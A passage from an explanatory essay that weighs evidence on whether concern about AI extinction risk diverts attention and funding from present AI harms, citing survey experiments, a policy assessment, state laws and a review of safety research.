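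The fall of 0.42 points in May is the only sign of distraction in the table. Its P value was 0.051 after correction for the many hypotheses tested, so a difference that large would appear by chance about 5% of the time if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05. The larger June experiment did not reproduce the fall, and people in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophic ones. Reading about extinction therefore seems to make people worry about it without worrying less about other harms.

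*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the paper and says that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically reduce attention to present problems. The participants read a handful of headlines, whereas a politician may hear the same warnings from lobbyists and advisers for years. Participants were most concerned about bias, misinformation and job losses, so the results apply only indirectly to cyberattacks.

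Attitudes are also weak evidence about budgets. Suppose voters rate their concern about present harms at 8 out of 10 and about catastrophe at 4, and a legislature divides $900 million in proportion to those ratings. Programmes for present harms get $600 million. If concern about catastrophe rises to 5 and the other rating stays at 8, they get only $554 million. A survey would show no distraction, but the programmes would have lost $46 million. If the new concern instead persuaded the legislature to raise the total to $975 million, they would keep their $600 million. The experiments cannot show which would happen. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the results count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

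Swoboda and colleagues examined the institutional version of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. As they reconstruct it, the argument is that such talk distracts because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies direct public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI systems that do not exist yet. They asked whether each effect had happened, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

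The assessment found most of the argument that extinction risk distracts from other AI harms unsupported. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear does. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and tobacco companies did so by playing down the dangers of their products. Governor Newsom signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, the bill aimed at catastrophic risk. Some distraction is possible, according to the assessment, because a measure such as removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. Risto Uuk, one of the main contributors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

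The evidence about politicians is now out of date. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws about catastrophic risk from frontier models, and in September 2026 an American president signed an accord on superintelligence, so it is no longer plausible that legislators ignore future AI. But this attention is a distraction only if it leads them to neglect something else. The three state laws don't show that it has, and they cover some cyberattacks as well as loss of control.

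Researchers were also still working on practical problems, at least until 2023. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few explicitly addressed extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete way to reduce some risk. The count leaves out unpublished work inside AI companies, and one paper on extinction might get more attention from ministers than many papers on software testing. Kasirzadeh still thinks the extinction scenario has too much influence on public debate. She wants governments to start with failures that engineers can observe, and expects success with these to make long-term work easier to fund.

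Her proposal resembles Baum's, although she puts present harms first and he is more worried about catastrophe. Both hope that people who support the near-term measures will later support the rest. Nobody has tested whether this happens. Voters who see hospital security improve might gain confidence in AI policy and pay for more of it, or they might decide that the government has dealt with AI and turn to other issues.

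Researchers could test the distraction argument directly by tracking money and staff. They could record how much agencies spent on hospital security or on enforcing discrimination law before and after their governments took up the risk of extinction from AI, then compare the changes with those at similar agencies in countries that paid this risk less attention. They could use the same records to check whether concern about cyberattacks draws resources away from extreme risks. For example, a minister who hears about AI only as a source of cyberattacks may buy better defences for government networks and cut the team that studies loss of control.
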